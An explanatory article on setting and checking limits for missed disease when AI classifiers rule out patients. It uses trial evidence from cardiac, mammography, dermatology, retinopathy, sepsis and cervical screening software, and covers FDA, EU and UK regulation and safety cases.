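RAPIDx AI tested advice on real doctors. Twelve emergency departments in South Australia took part, and the researchers randomly assigned six of them to use software that interprets raised troponin results. It estimates whether the patient has had a type 1 heart attack or some other injury to the heart, and recommends what to do next. The other six carried on as usual. The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. These results come from the European Society of Cardiology, ESC (2024), and from the American College of Cardiology's summary, ACC's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024):

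| | With software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within 6 months | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| Invasive angiography, where the software did not indicate a type 1 heart attack | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Statins, where the software indicated a type 1 heart attack | 82% | 68% |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days of going home from the emergency department | 0.86% | 1.1% |

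The advice seems to have changed what doctors did. They ordered angiography (threading a tube into the heart's arteries to take X-rays) for 66 of the 1,265 patients the software classified as probably not having had a type 1 heart attack. At the usual-care rate, they would have ordered it for about 119. Some of the 66 may have needed it, since doctors can have information the software lacks. With only six hospitals in each group, existing differences between hospitals could also explain part of the gap.

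Patients were no better off at six months. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.14, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Kristina Lambrakis, the lead researcher, said doctors would probably have to use the software more for outcomes to improve. The trial's design paper, *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025), lists a planned 12-month outcome, so the six-month result may not be the final one.

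The last row of the table is the closest to a rule-out, because it counts serious events among people doctors sent home. Hospitals with the software had 40 events among 4,664 such people, and the others had 48 among 4,350. If we ignore differences between hospitals, a 95% interval for the change runs from about 6.5 fewer events per 1,000 people sent home to 1.6 more. The researchers called the software safe because the p-value for non-inferiority was below 0.001. Neither society's summary gives the margin used for that p-value, so readers can't tell how much extra harm would have counted as acceptable.

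The result is also diluted, because at least two-thirds of the 9,014 people sent home were not among the 3,029 with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. If the software's advice had led doctors to send home more of the wrong patients from that smaller group, the overall average might barely have changed.

Even a rule-out that works may not send patients home sooner. The PRESC1SE-MI trial compared two fixed troponin protocols, without machine learning, in 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries. One repeats the blood test after an hour and the other after three. The laboratory magazine CLP (2026) reports that 1.1% of patients on the faster protocol died or had a new type 1 heart attack within 30 days, compared with 1.2% on the slower one. But patients on the faster protocol spent just as long in the emergency department, and doctors discharged no more of them directly. A hospital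 that wants a classifier to free up beds should therefore measure how long patients stay as well as how many the classifier rules out.

### A margin is a budget for extra harm

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new method is not worse than the current one by more than a stated amount, called the margin. The margin is a risk budget because it sets the largest increase in a named error that people will accept in return for another advantage, such as less work for radiologists. The researchers calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods, and the new method passes if the unfavourable end of the interval is inside the margin.

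The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI software to decide how many radiologists should read each screening mammogram. European guidelines recommend two, which *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes as hard to sustain in several countries because there are too few specialists. In MASAI, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

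*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, its main outcome, among 105,915 women. Interval cancers are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% margin.

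Here is what those ratios mean for 100,000 women, taking the rate without AI as the baseline:

| | Ratio | Interval cancers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 1.00 | 176 | |
| Margin | 1.20 | 211 | 35 more |
| Upper end of the interval | 1.18 | 208 | 32 more |
| Best estimate | 0.88 | 155 | 21 fewer |
| Lower end of the interval | 0.65 | 114 | 62 fewer |

The non-inferiority margin was 35 extra missed cancers per 100,000 women, and the result does not rule out 32. AI more likely reduced interval cancers than increased them. But the finding of non-inferiority is little reassurance to someone who would not have accepted 32 extra cancers.

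The baseline is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 2.15 per 1,000, so a 20% margin could mean anywhere from 28 to 43 extra cancers per 100,000. This is a drawback of stating a risk budget as a percentage of the rate under current care.

MASAI also passed more narrowly than the ratio of 0.88 suggests. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If there had been 93 in both groups, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed although the two methods performed identically. Two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would probably have made it fail. A trial would need about 470 interval cancers in each group, or roughly 270,000 women per group, to give a method exactly as good as current care an 80% chance of passing, which is five times as many as MASAI had.

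Margins can also compound. Suppose a screening programme accepts a system that misses 20% more cancers than its radiologists do, then uses that system as the comparator for the next one. After three such steps, misses could be 73% higher than the radiologists', even if every system passed its trial. The programme should keep the original comparator or shrink the margin.

Gommers and colleagues also found a higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, but overdiagnosis may account for some of the increase. The figures imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 77, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Radiologists would probably have found many of the other extra cancers at a later screening, and finding them early may well help, but some might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that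 screening detects, so overdiagnosis raises it. The interval cancer rate is a better measure for a risk budget because overdiagnosis doesn't improve it.

MASAI measured the care women received, including how radiologists responded to the software, which a test of the software alone could not do. But at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial is good evidence for replacing the second reader on low-scoring images and provides little evidence about removing both readers.

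### Leaving mammograms unread

Researchers are now testing the removal of both readers for some mammograms. In a study in Córdoba, Spain, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, and software alone cleared the rest. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this raised the cancer detection rate by 15% and the recall rate by nearly as much. Because the two rates rose by similar proportions, a recalled woman was about as likely to have cancer as before.

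Bernstein and colleagues assumed a gain like these extra detections when they chose their cut-off for mammograms. They add that radiologists may also do better simply because they know software has selected the images, and warn that the same influences could lead to more needless recalls. The Spanish figures fit both predictions, although AI could have helped with the remaining images in other ways.

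A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers were among the unread two-thirds. Past Norwegian screens give some idea. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women, 688 of whom had cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It calculates what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring images. The last column below is arithmetic from its figures:

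| Images left unread | Reading saved | Cancers missed, out of 688 | Readings saved per extra cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 3,677 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 2,550 |
| Scores 1–7, and 8–9 in denser breasts | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) | 514 |

Moving from the second row to the third misses 12 more cancers and avoids only 6,172 readings, or about 514 readings per missed cancer. A programme willing to do 1,000 readings to find one cancer should therefore stop at the second row, even though the overall miss rate at the third is still below 5%.

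If the Spanish results carried over, losing about 3% of detectable cancers among unread images would be a small loss compared with a 15% gain in detection overall. Confirming this requires data on interval cancers, which take about two years to appear.

The ScreenTrustMRI trial used an AI score to offer more testing to women who would have had no further tests under current care. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, women with a negative mammogram could join if their score was in the top 6.9%, and the researchers randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. The main outcome was advanced breast cancer within 27 months, which included interval cancers, tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes.

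Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was more than five times as common without the scan. This is strong evidence that the scan helps people with high scores. It doesn't show that the other 93% are safe without it, because none of them had the scan.

### Skin cancer checks in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, classifies photographs that staff take of suspicious patches of skin. If it indicates cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it indicates a harmless lesion, the patient can be discharged without seeing a specialist.

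NICE, which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, has conditionally recommended DERM for reasons given in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. UK dermatology services receive a million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, but only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Early evidence suggests that automated use of DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent cases that reach a dermatologist, compared with having dermatologists assess photographs remotely.

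*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues), a poster apparently by DERM's makers, reports a negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, and 99.5% for all skin cancers. If DERM assessed all 600,000 urgent referrals and sent half of them home, a negative predictive value of 99.5% would mean 1,500 missed skin cancers a year, about 4% of the 36,000 total, and 99.9% would mean about 300 missed melanomas. This is only an illustration, since the published figures may count lesions rather than patients, and current care misses some cancers too.

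It is therefore more useful to compare DERM with dermatologists, which NHS England commissioned the consultancy Edge Health to do. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* compares DERM's results on 33,693 lesions, 835 of them melanomas, with a review of published studies of dermatologists. It concludes that DERM is at least as good as a face-to-face appointment at excluding melanoma.

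The comparison uses negative predictive value, adjusted to the same prevalence. Only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so even discharging people at random would achieve 97.5% on this measure. Sensitivity is therefore a harder test. In its slides, Skin Analytics compares DERM's results with separate targets for melanoma and the two most common other skin cancers, squamous cell and basal cell carcinoma. Separate targets make sense because basal cell carcinoma is common and rarely spreads, so good results for it could hide missed melanomas in a combined figure.

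These figures leave dermatologists with three reasons for caution. First, many outcomes may be missing. Skin Analytics reports that DERM has assessed more than 150,000 NHS patients, but its performance analysis covers 31,075 lesion outcomes. The two figures may refer to different periods, but verification bias is a risk if most of the missing outcomes belong to people who went home. Second, *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* itself says that a lack of independently assessed real-world data has held back autonomous use. Third, a limit on the risk per lesion does not limit the risk per patient. Someone who comes in with a harmless mole may have a melanoma on their back that nobody photographed, and a dermatologist who examined their skin could find it.

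### Who still looks, and when to stop

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends keeping a human second reader for images of patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years in which the NHS is collecting evidence. DERM has so far performed similarly for these patients and others, but they make up fewer of the cases and skin cancer is rarer among them. The second reader is justified, because if 17 of the 835 melanomas in Edge Health's data had been in these patients and DERM had detected all 17, its miss rate for them could still be as high as 16%.

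Giving everyone a second read is safer but uses up the time DERM is supposed to save. NIHR ARC KSS, a research collaboration in south-east England, estimated that using DERM in hospitals returns £1.70 for every £1 spent, and that dropping the second read could raise this to £2.00. In primary care, dropping it would lower the return from £1.10 to £1.00. The second reader more than pays for itself there, possibly by also preventing some needless referrals. The collaboration also noted that the shortage of dermatologists could limit a national roll-out with a second read.

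Re-reading a random sample takes less work, but the number of misses it finds depends on how rare the disease is. If 0.5% of discharged lesions are cancers, re-reading 1,000 of them would turn up about five, provided the second reader recognised them. In the Norwegian data, the images with scores of 1 to 5 contained one radiologist-detectable cancer per 3,677, so re-reading 1,000 would usually turn up none. A breast-screening programme therefore has to rely mainly on cancer registries to find its misses, and on the detection rate for an early warning. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results from such an early check in MASAI. Among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which was enough to show that detection had not collapsed.

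Patients can catch some of the remaining errors if someone tells them how. The service should tell people whom DERM sends home that software assessed the photograph, that it misses some cancers, and that they should come back if the lesion grows, bleeds or changes colour. It should also let them return without rejoining the back of the queue. The service shouldn't count this advice towards its risk budget unless it has checked how many people act on it, because reassurance from a cancer clinic may make patients less likely to return.

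NICE allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while services record outcomes such as how many lesions it classifies as benign and how many referrals still lead to a face-to-face appointment. NHS England is also setting up an independent group to advise on the data. Neither arrangement sets the number of missed cancers that should lead a hospital to switch DERM off, so each hospital needs its own threshold. With a 5% limit on missed melanomas, for example, a hospital might suspend automatic discharge if DERM missed 10 or more of 100 confirmed melanomas. A classifier that misses exactly 5% of melanomas would reach that threshold only about 3% of the time. If the hospital checks repeatedly, it needs a sequential alarm instead.

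Automatic discharge should also stop after a software update until someone has checked the threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography product on the same Norwegian programme's images. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. With a cut-off at the top score, the update would have reduced the share of these cancers below it from 12.9% to 6.5%, but the next update could raise that share. MASAI used the older version, so even its result doesn't automatically apply to the newer one.

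## Meeting regulators' requirements

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged at least one classifier against a preset miss rate, but its written requirements for that type of device set no maximum for it. European and British law also leave that limit to the manufacturer. A hospital with its own risk budget therefore can't assume that an authorised product meets it, and needs to look at what the regulator checked.

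### Which software FDA reviews

Software that helps to diagnose disease is normally a medical device under American law, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. FDA (2026) explains the exemption in guidance that it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
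2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and single test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads X-rays, mammograms, heart tracings or photographs of skin fails the first criterion. FDA's examples of devices also include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough. Single blood results count as ordinary medical information, but using them doesn't exempt software that rules out heart attacks. FDA lists software that identifies possible heart attacks from electrocardiogram reports and cardiac enzyme results as a device, because such software gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. Sepsis alarms are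 devices for the same reasons.

FDA relaxed its approach to the third criterion in the January guidance. In the 2022 version, it treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. A specific output still fails the criterion, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the guidance's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted events in the next 24 hours, FDA would still regulate it.

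The 2022 version excluded urgent decisions under both the third and fourth criteria. The new version relies mainly on the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. An emergency rule-out is a device under both versions.

FDA does not plan to enforce its device requirements for software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, though it would for similar software for acute back pain after an injury. The chronic pain software is the closest example to a classifier that chooses between "no action" and "additional testing". By analogy, a classifier that uses age, symptoms and single blood results to advise on testing for a slow-moving disease might reach American hospitals without any FDA review of its miss rate.

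It's hard to tell which classifiers need review. When a patient's risk is close to the test threshold, testing and not testing can both be reasonable, so it isn't obvious that "only one option is clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear how far ahead software must predict to avoid review. They also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated.

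None of the four criteria sets an error rate, so a score that misses a fifth of ill people could qualify for exemption as long as its maker discloses enough for doctors to judge it. FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by describing the inputs, the development data and the validation results, and by telling the doctor when a patient's data are missing. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, is a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the mix of cases or the reasons for each recommendation. A hospital considering exempt software should ask for all of this information, since FDA may not have checked any of it.

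JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The decision-support guidance of 29 January still cites the withdrawn document as existing policy.

### A 15% limit on missed eye disease

FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs taken in primary care. The clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist if the software detects more than mild disease, and otherwise advises another screening later. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of FDA's decision summary, gives the trial's goals as 85.0% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The sensitivity goal sets a 15% budget for the miss rate.

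The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary-care sites. These are the results for the 819 who had both a result from the software and a specialist grading:

| | More than mild disease | No more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

The software missed 25 of 198 people with the disease, a miss rate of 12.6%. Its specificity was 89.5%, and its false-omission rate was 4.3%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software exceeded all its preset endpoints.

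The observed miss rate is within the budget, but the trial doesn't firmly establish that the true rate is too. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 18%. If it were 15%, the trial would still have had about a one in five chance of producing 25 misses or fewer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 15%, the software would have had to miss no more than about 21 of the 198.

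Missing results add to the uncertainty. Thirty-five participants had no completed specialist grading, and if all of them had the disease, sensitivity would be 80.7%, below the goal. Another 38 got no result from the software because their images were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Under the product's warnings, clinics should retest such patients immediately or refer them. A clinic that sent them home instead would miss 35 of 208 people with the disease (17%), including these 10.

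A 15% limit would be far too loose for heart attacks. FDA considered the risk of missing retinopathy low partly because the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings give more chances to find it. The software also detected everyone whose retinopathy had reached a more severe grade. But screening again helps only if the second result can differ from the first. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure 10 times, and 23 got the same result every time. If the software misses someone's early disease this year and the eye doesn't change, it will probably miss it next year too.

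FDA's requirements for later software of this type don't repeat the 85% goal. Manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, all with confidence intervals, and must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. IDx-DR's figures may still serve as an informal benchmark, because a later product can reach the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. According to the decision summary, the submission contained no specific information on patients' perspectives, so patients apparently had no documented say in the 15% allowance for missed cases.

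### A sepsis score with no limit on misses

Sepsis ImmunoScore, which FDA authorised in 2024, puts hospital patients with suspected sepsis into four risk bands. It uses up to 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood results. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* gives the results of the validation study at three hospitals:

| Risk band | Score | Patients | Had or developed sepsis within 24 hours |
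|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3.0%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (12.7%) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (36.6%) |
| Very high | 87.2 or more | 33 | 23 (69.7%) |

The developers chose the boundary of the low band to give high sensitivity with a false-positive rate of 50%. They based the 50% on current care, in which about half of patients without sepsis get antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. This method fixes the false-positive rate and accepts whatever miss rate results, whereas a risk budget for missed disease would fix the miss rate.

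In the new hospitals, 322 of the 547 patients without sepsis (59%) scored above the low band, rather than 50%. Using the low band to rule out sepsis would miss 7 of the 151 septic patients (4.6%). FDA hasn't authorised that use, and the instructions include a warning to doctors not to rely on the score alone.

The study's main goal was for the share of patients with sepsis to rise from band to band, and the confidence intervals of the low and high bands, and of the medium and very high bands, could not overlap. The AUROC also had to exceed 0.75, and it was 0.81. None of these goals directly limits the number of septic patients in the low band. If that band had contained 29 septic patients instead of 7, with the other bands unchanged, the study would still have met its main goal, with a miss rate of 17%.

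FDA examined the seven misses because a low score could delay treatment. None of the seven patients died, compared with 12.8% of septic patients overall, and FDA took this and other outcomes as signs of milder illness. Seven patients are too few to show that, because even if each had faced a 12.8% risk of death, there would have been a 38% chance that all survived. Researchers also calculated the scores afterwards, partly from frozen blood samples, so no doctor had delayed treatment because of a low score.

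The four bands contain 151 septic patients, but FDA's comparison includes 164. The other 13 presumably had no score, since the software gives none when any of 12 required measurements is missing. A hospital that treated a missing score as reassuring could miss up to 20 of the 164, or 12%. A hospital's protocol for any rule-out should therefore state that a missing score is never a reason to do nothing.

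In its classification order, FDA (2024) set requirements for all software of this type. Performance goals "must be clinically justified", but the order gives no figures. Manufacturers also need a plan to monitor performance in real use, find the causes of any change and tell users how well the software currently performs. The order doesn't specify how manufacturers should find out what happened to patients with low scores, which is the hardest part of measuring misses.

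### Cervical smears that nobody read

FDA allowed software to clear some samples without a human reader as early as 1998. The software, AutoPap, examined slides of cervical cells for signs of cancer and precancerous changes. According to *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of FDA's approval record, it could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. It also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. The approval excluded slides the laboratory had designated "high risk". A later approval, which PubAnnotation reproduces, extended the same percentages to slides prepared by a newer method.

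A laboratory with 10,000 eligible slides would leave up to 2,500 unread and give at least 1,500 a second look. The 25% cap limits how much work the software can remove, and only indirectly limits missed disease. Software that picked slides at random would leave about a quarter of the abnormal ones unread, so software with any skill should leave fewer.

The 15% second manual review gives the laboratory a chance to catch mistakes by its human readers. It doesn't cover the unread slides, because they haven't had a first manual review, but catching the readers' mistakes may make up for some of the software's misses. Bernstein and colleagues used the same reasoning when they chose a breast-screening cut-off with no net increase in missed cancers.

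*FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, in Oncology NEWS International, reports that AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives compared with current practice in a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. The study tested AutoPap in its intended use, which presumably included the second reviews. A laboratory that skipped those reviews but still left a quarter of its slides unread couldn't rely on that result.

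### Changing an authorised classifier

Retraining a model or moving its cut-off can change the miss rate, so an authorisation has to define which changes need a new review. IDx-DR's manufacturer gave FDA a protocol that specified how large a change would require a new submission. For a later version, described in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the manufacturer reanalysed data from 850 participants in the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7%. Reusing the same participants makes versions easier to compare, but each reuse weakens the evidence because the developers already know the earlier results.

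American law also allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the authorisation, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

Such a plan could suit a classifier that needs a different cut-off at each hospital. If the budget for the miss rate were 3%, for example, the plan might let a hospital adopt a local cut-off that misses no more than 3 of 300 ill patients. A cut-off with a true miss rate of 3% would pass this test only about 2% of the time. The plan would also need to specify the order in which the hospital tries cut-offs and what happens if none passes.

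The classifier in the running example has a true miss rate of 2%. At its current cut-off, it would pass only about 15% of the time, so most hospitals would need more cases or a more cautious cut-off.

The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as a language model that suggests diagnoses. In a discussion paper published on 18 August, it asked for comments on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper is a consultation, so it creates no new duties for manufacturers.

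### European and British rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government designates to assess devices. The manufacturer has to show that the software performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The regulation sets no general limit on missed cases.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a risk budget. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the providers define beforehand, and to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A manufacturer could meet the testing requirement with a limit on the miss rate and a confidence level, but it could also choose overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of missed disease. In 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems,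 so hospitals can't yet rely on manufacturers to provide this information.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, and its rules also require the benefits to outweigh the risks. NICE makes its recommendations separately, and these can be temporary while services collect more evidence, as with DERM.

### Conformal guarantees as evidence

The FDA judged IDx-DR and Sepsis ImmunoScore on clinical studies with confidence intervals, and neither decision relied on a conformal guarantee. Two FDA decisions are too few to establish whether any regulator has ever accepted one.

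The requirements for these two types of device don't rule out using conformal risk control to choose a cut-off. But they require results from clinical testing, and the sepsis order requires test data separate from the data used to develop the algorithm. A developer should therefore expect to set the cut-off on one sample and measure the miss rate on another.

Applicants would also need to explain in the submission that the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible samples. With a 3% budget and 199 ill patients, the method allows five misses. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate is then 5.2%, so the phrase "a guaranteed miss rate of 3%" would mislead a reviewer.

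### Writing the argument down

Device manufacturers usually manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The standard requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify them.

A manufacturer that calculates the probability of harm over all patients can overlook a high miss rate. A classifier that misses 20% of ill people at a prevalence of 1% misses 20 of every 10,000 patients, the same number as the classifier in the running example. The risk file should therefore also record the miss rate.

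In England, the NHS clinical-safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough for a particular use. A clinician acting as clinical safety officer must approve the safety case.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, structures this kind of argument for machine learning. Developers start from what the whole system must do to be safe and work out what this requires of the model. They then justify the data, the training, the testing and how the model will operate in practice. At each stage they record the evidence and the assumptions behind it, so a reviewer can challenge one step without rejecting the whole case.

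### A short assurance case for the running example

Suppose the developers fix the cut-off and then collect the running example's 10,000 patients as a new test sample. Every patient has the definitive test, whatever the classifier advises. The hospital wants to claim that the miss rate is below 3%.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is below 3% | 20 misses among 1,000 ill patients, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 2.9% | Nobody adjusted the cut-off after seeing these results | The developers tried several cut-offs on this sample and reported the best |
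| The recorded outcomes are correct | Everyone had the definitive test, and experts rechecked the files of people the classifier ruled out | The definitive test finds nearly all disease | Two more ill people turn up among those ruled out |
| A 3% miss rate is acceptable | Even at 3%, the net benefit is 860 per 10,000 patients, compared with 816 for testing everyone | One miss is as bad as 49 needless tests | Patients and clinicians consider a miss worse than 120 needless tests |
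| Future patients will resemble the sample | The sample includes all eligible patients from the same hospitals over a full year | The disease, the blood tests and referral habits stay the same | A new variant, a different laboratory method, a software update or use in another department |
| The hospital will notice if the miss rate rises | A random audit of people ruled out, with a sequential alarm | People chosen for the audit come back for the test | The audit lapses, or many people refuse |

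The second row is the weakest part of the case. Two undetected cases among the 3,600 people recorded as healthy and ruled out would be enough to invalidate the main claim, because 22 misses among 1,002 ill patients would put the upper limit at 3.1%. Rechecking a random 300 of those files would probably find neither case. If the hospital can't be that sure of its outcomes, it should claim a miss rate below 4%, which would still hold with up to nine undetected cases. It would then need to confirm that 4% is acceptable, which at this cut-off means judging a miss to be no worse than 90 needless tests.

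The safety case also covers only the classifier's advice, so it doesn't count ill people who are flagged but never get the test. To show that the hospital as a whole misses fewer than 3% of ill people, it would need another row, with evidence from appointment and laboratory records that nearly everyone advised to have a test gets one.
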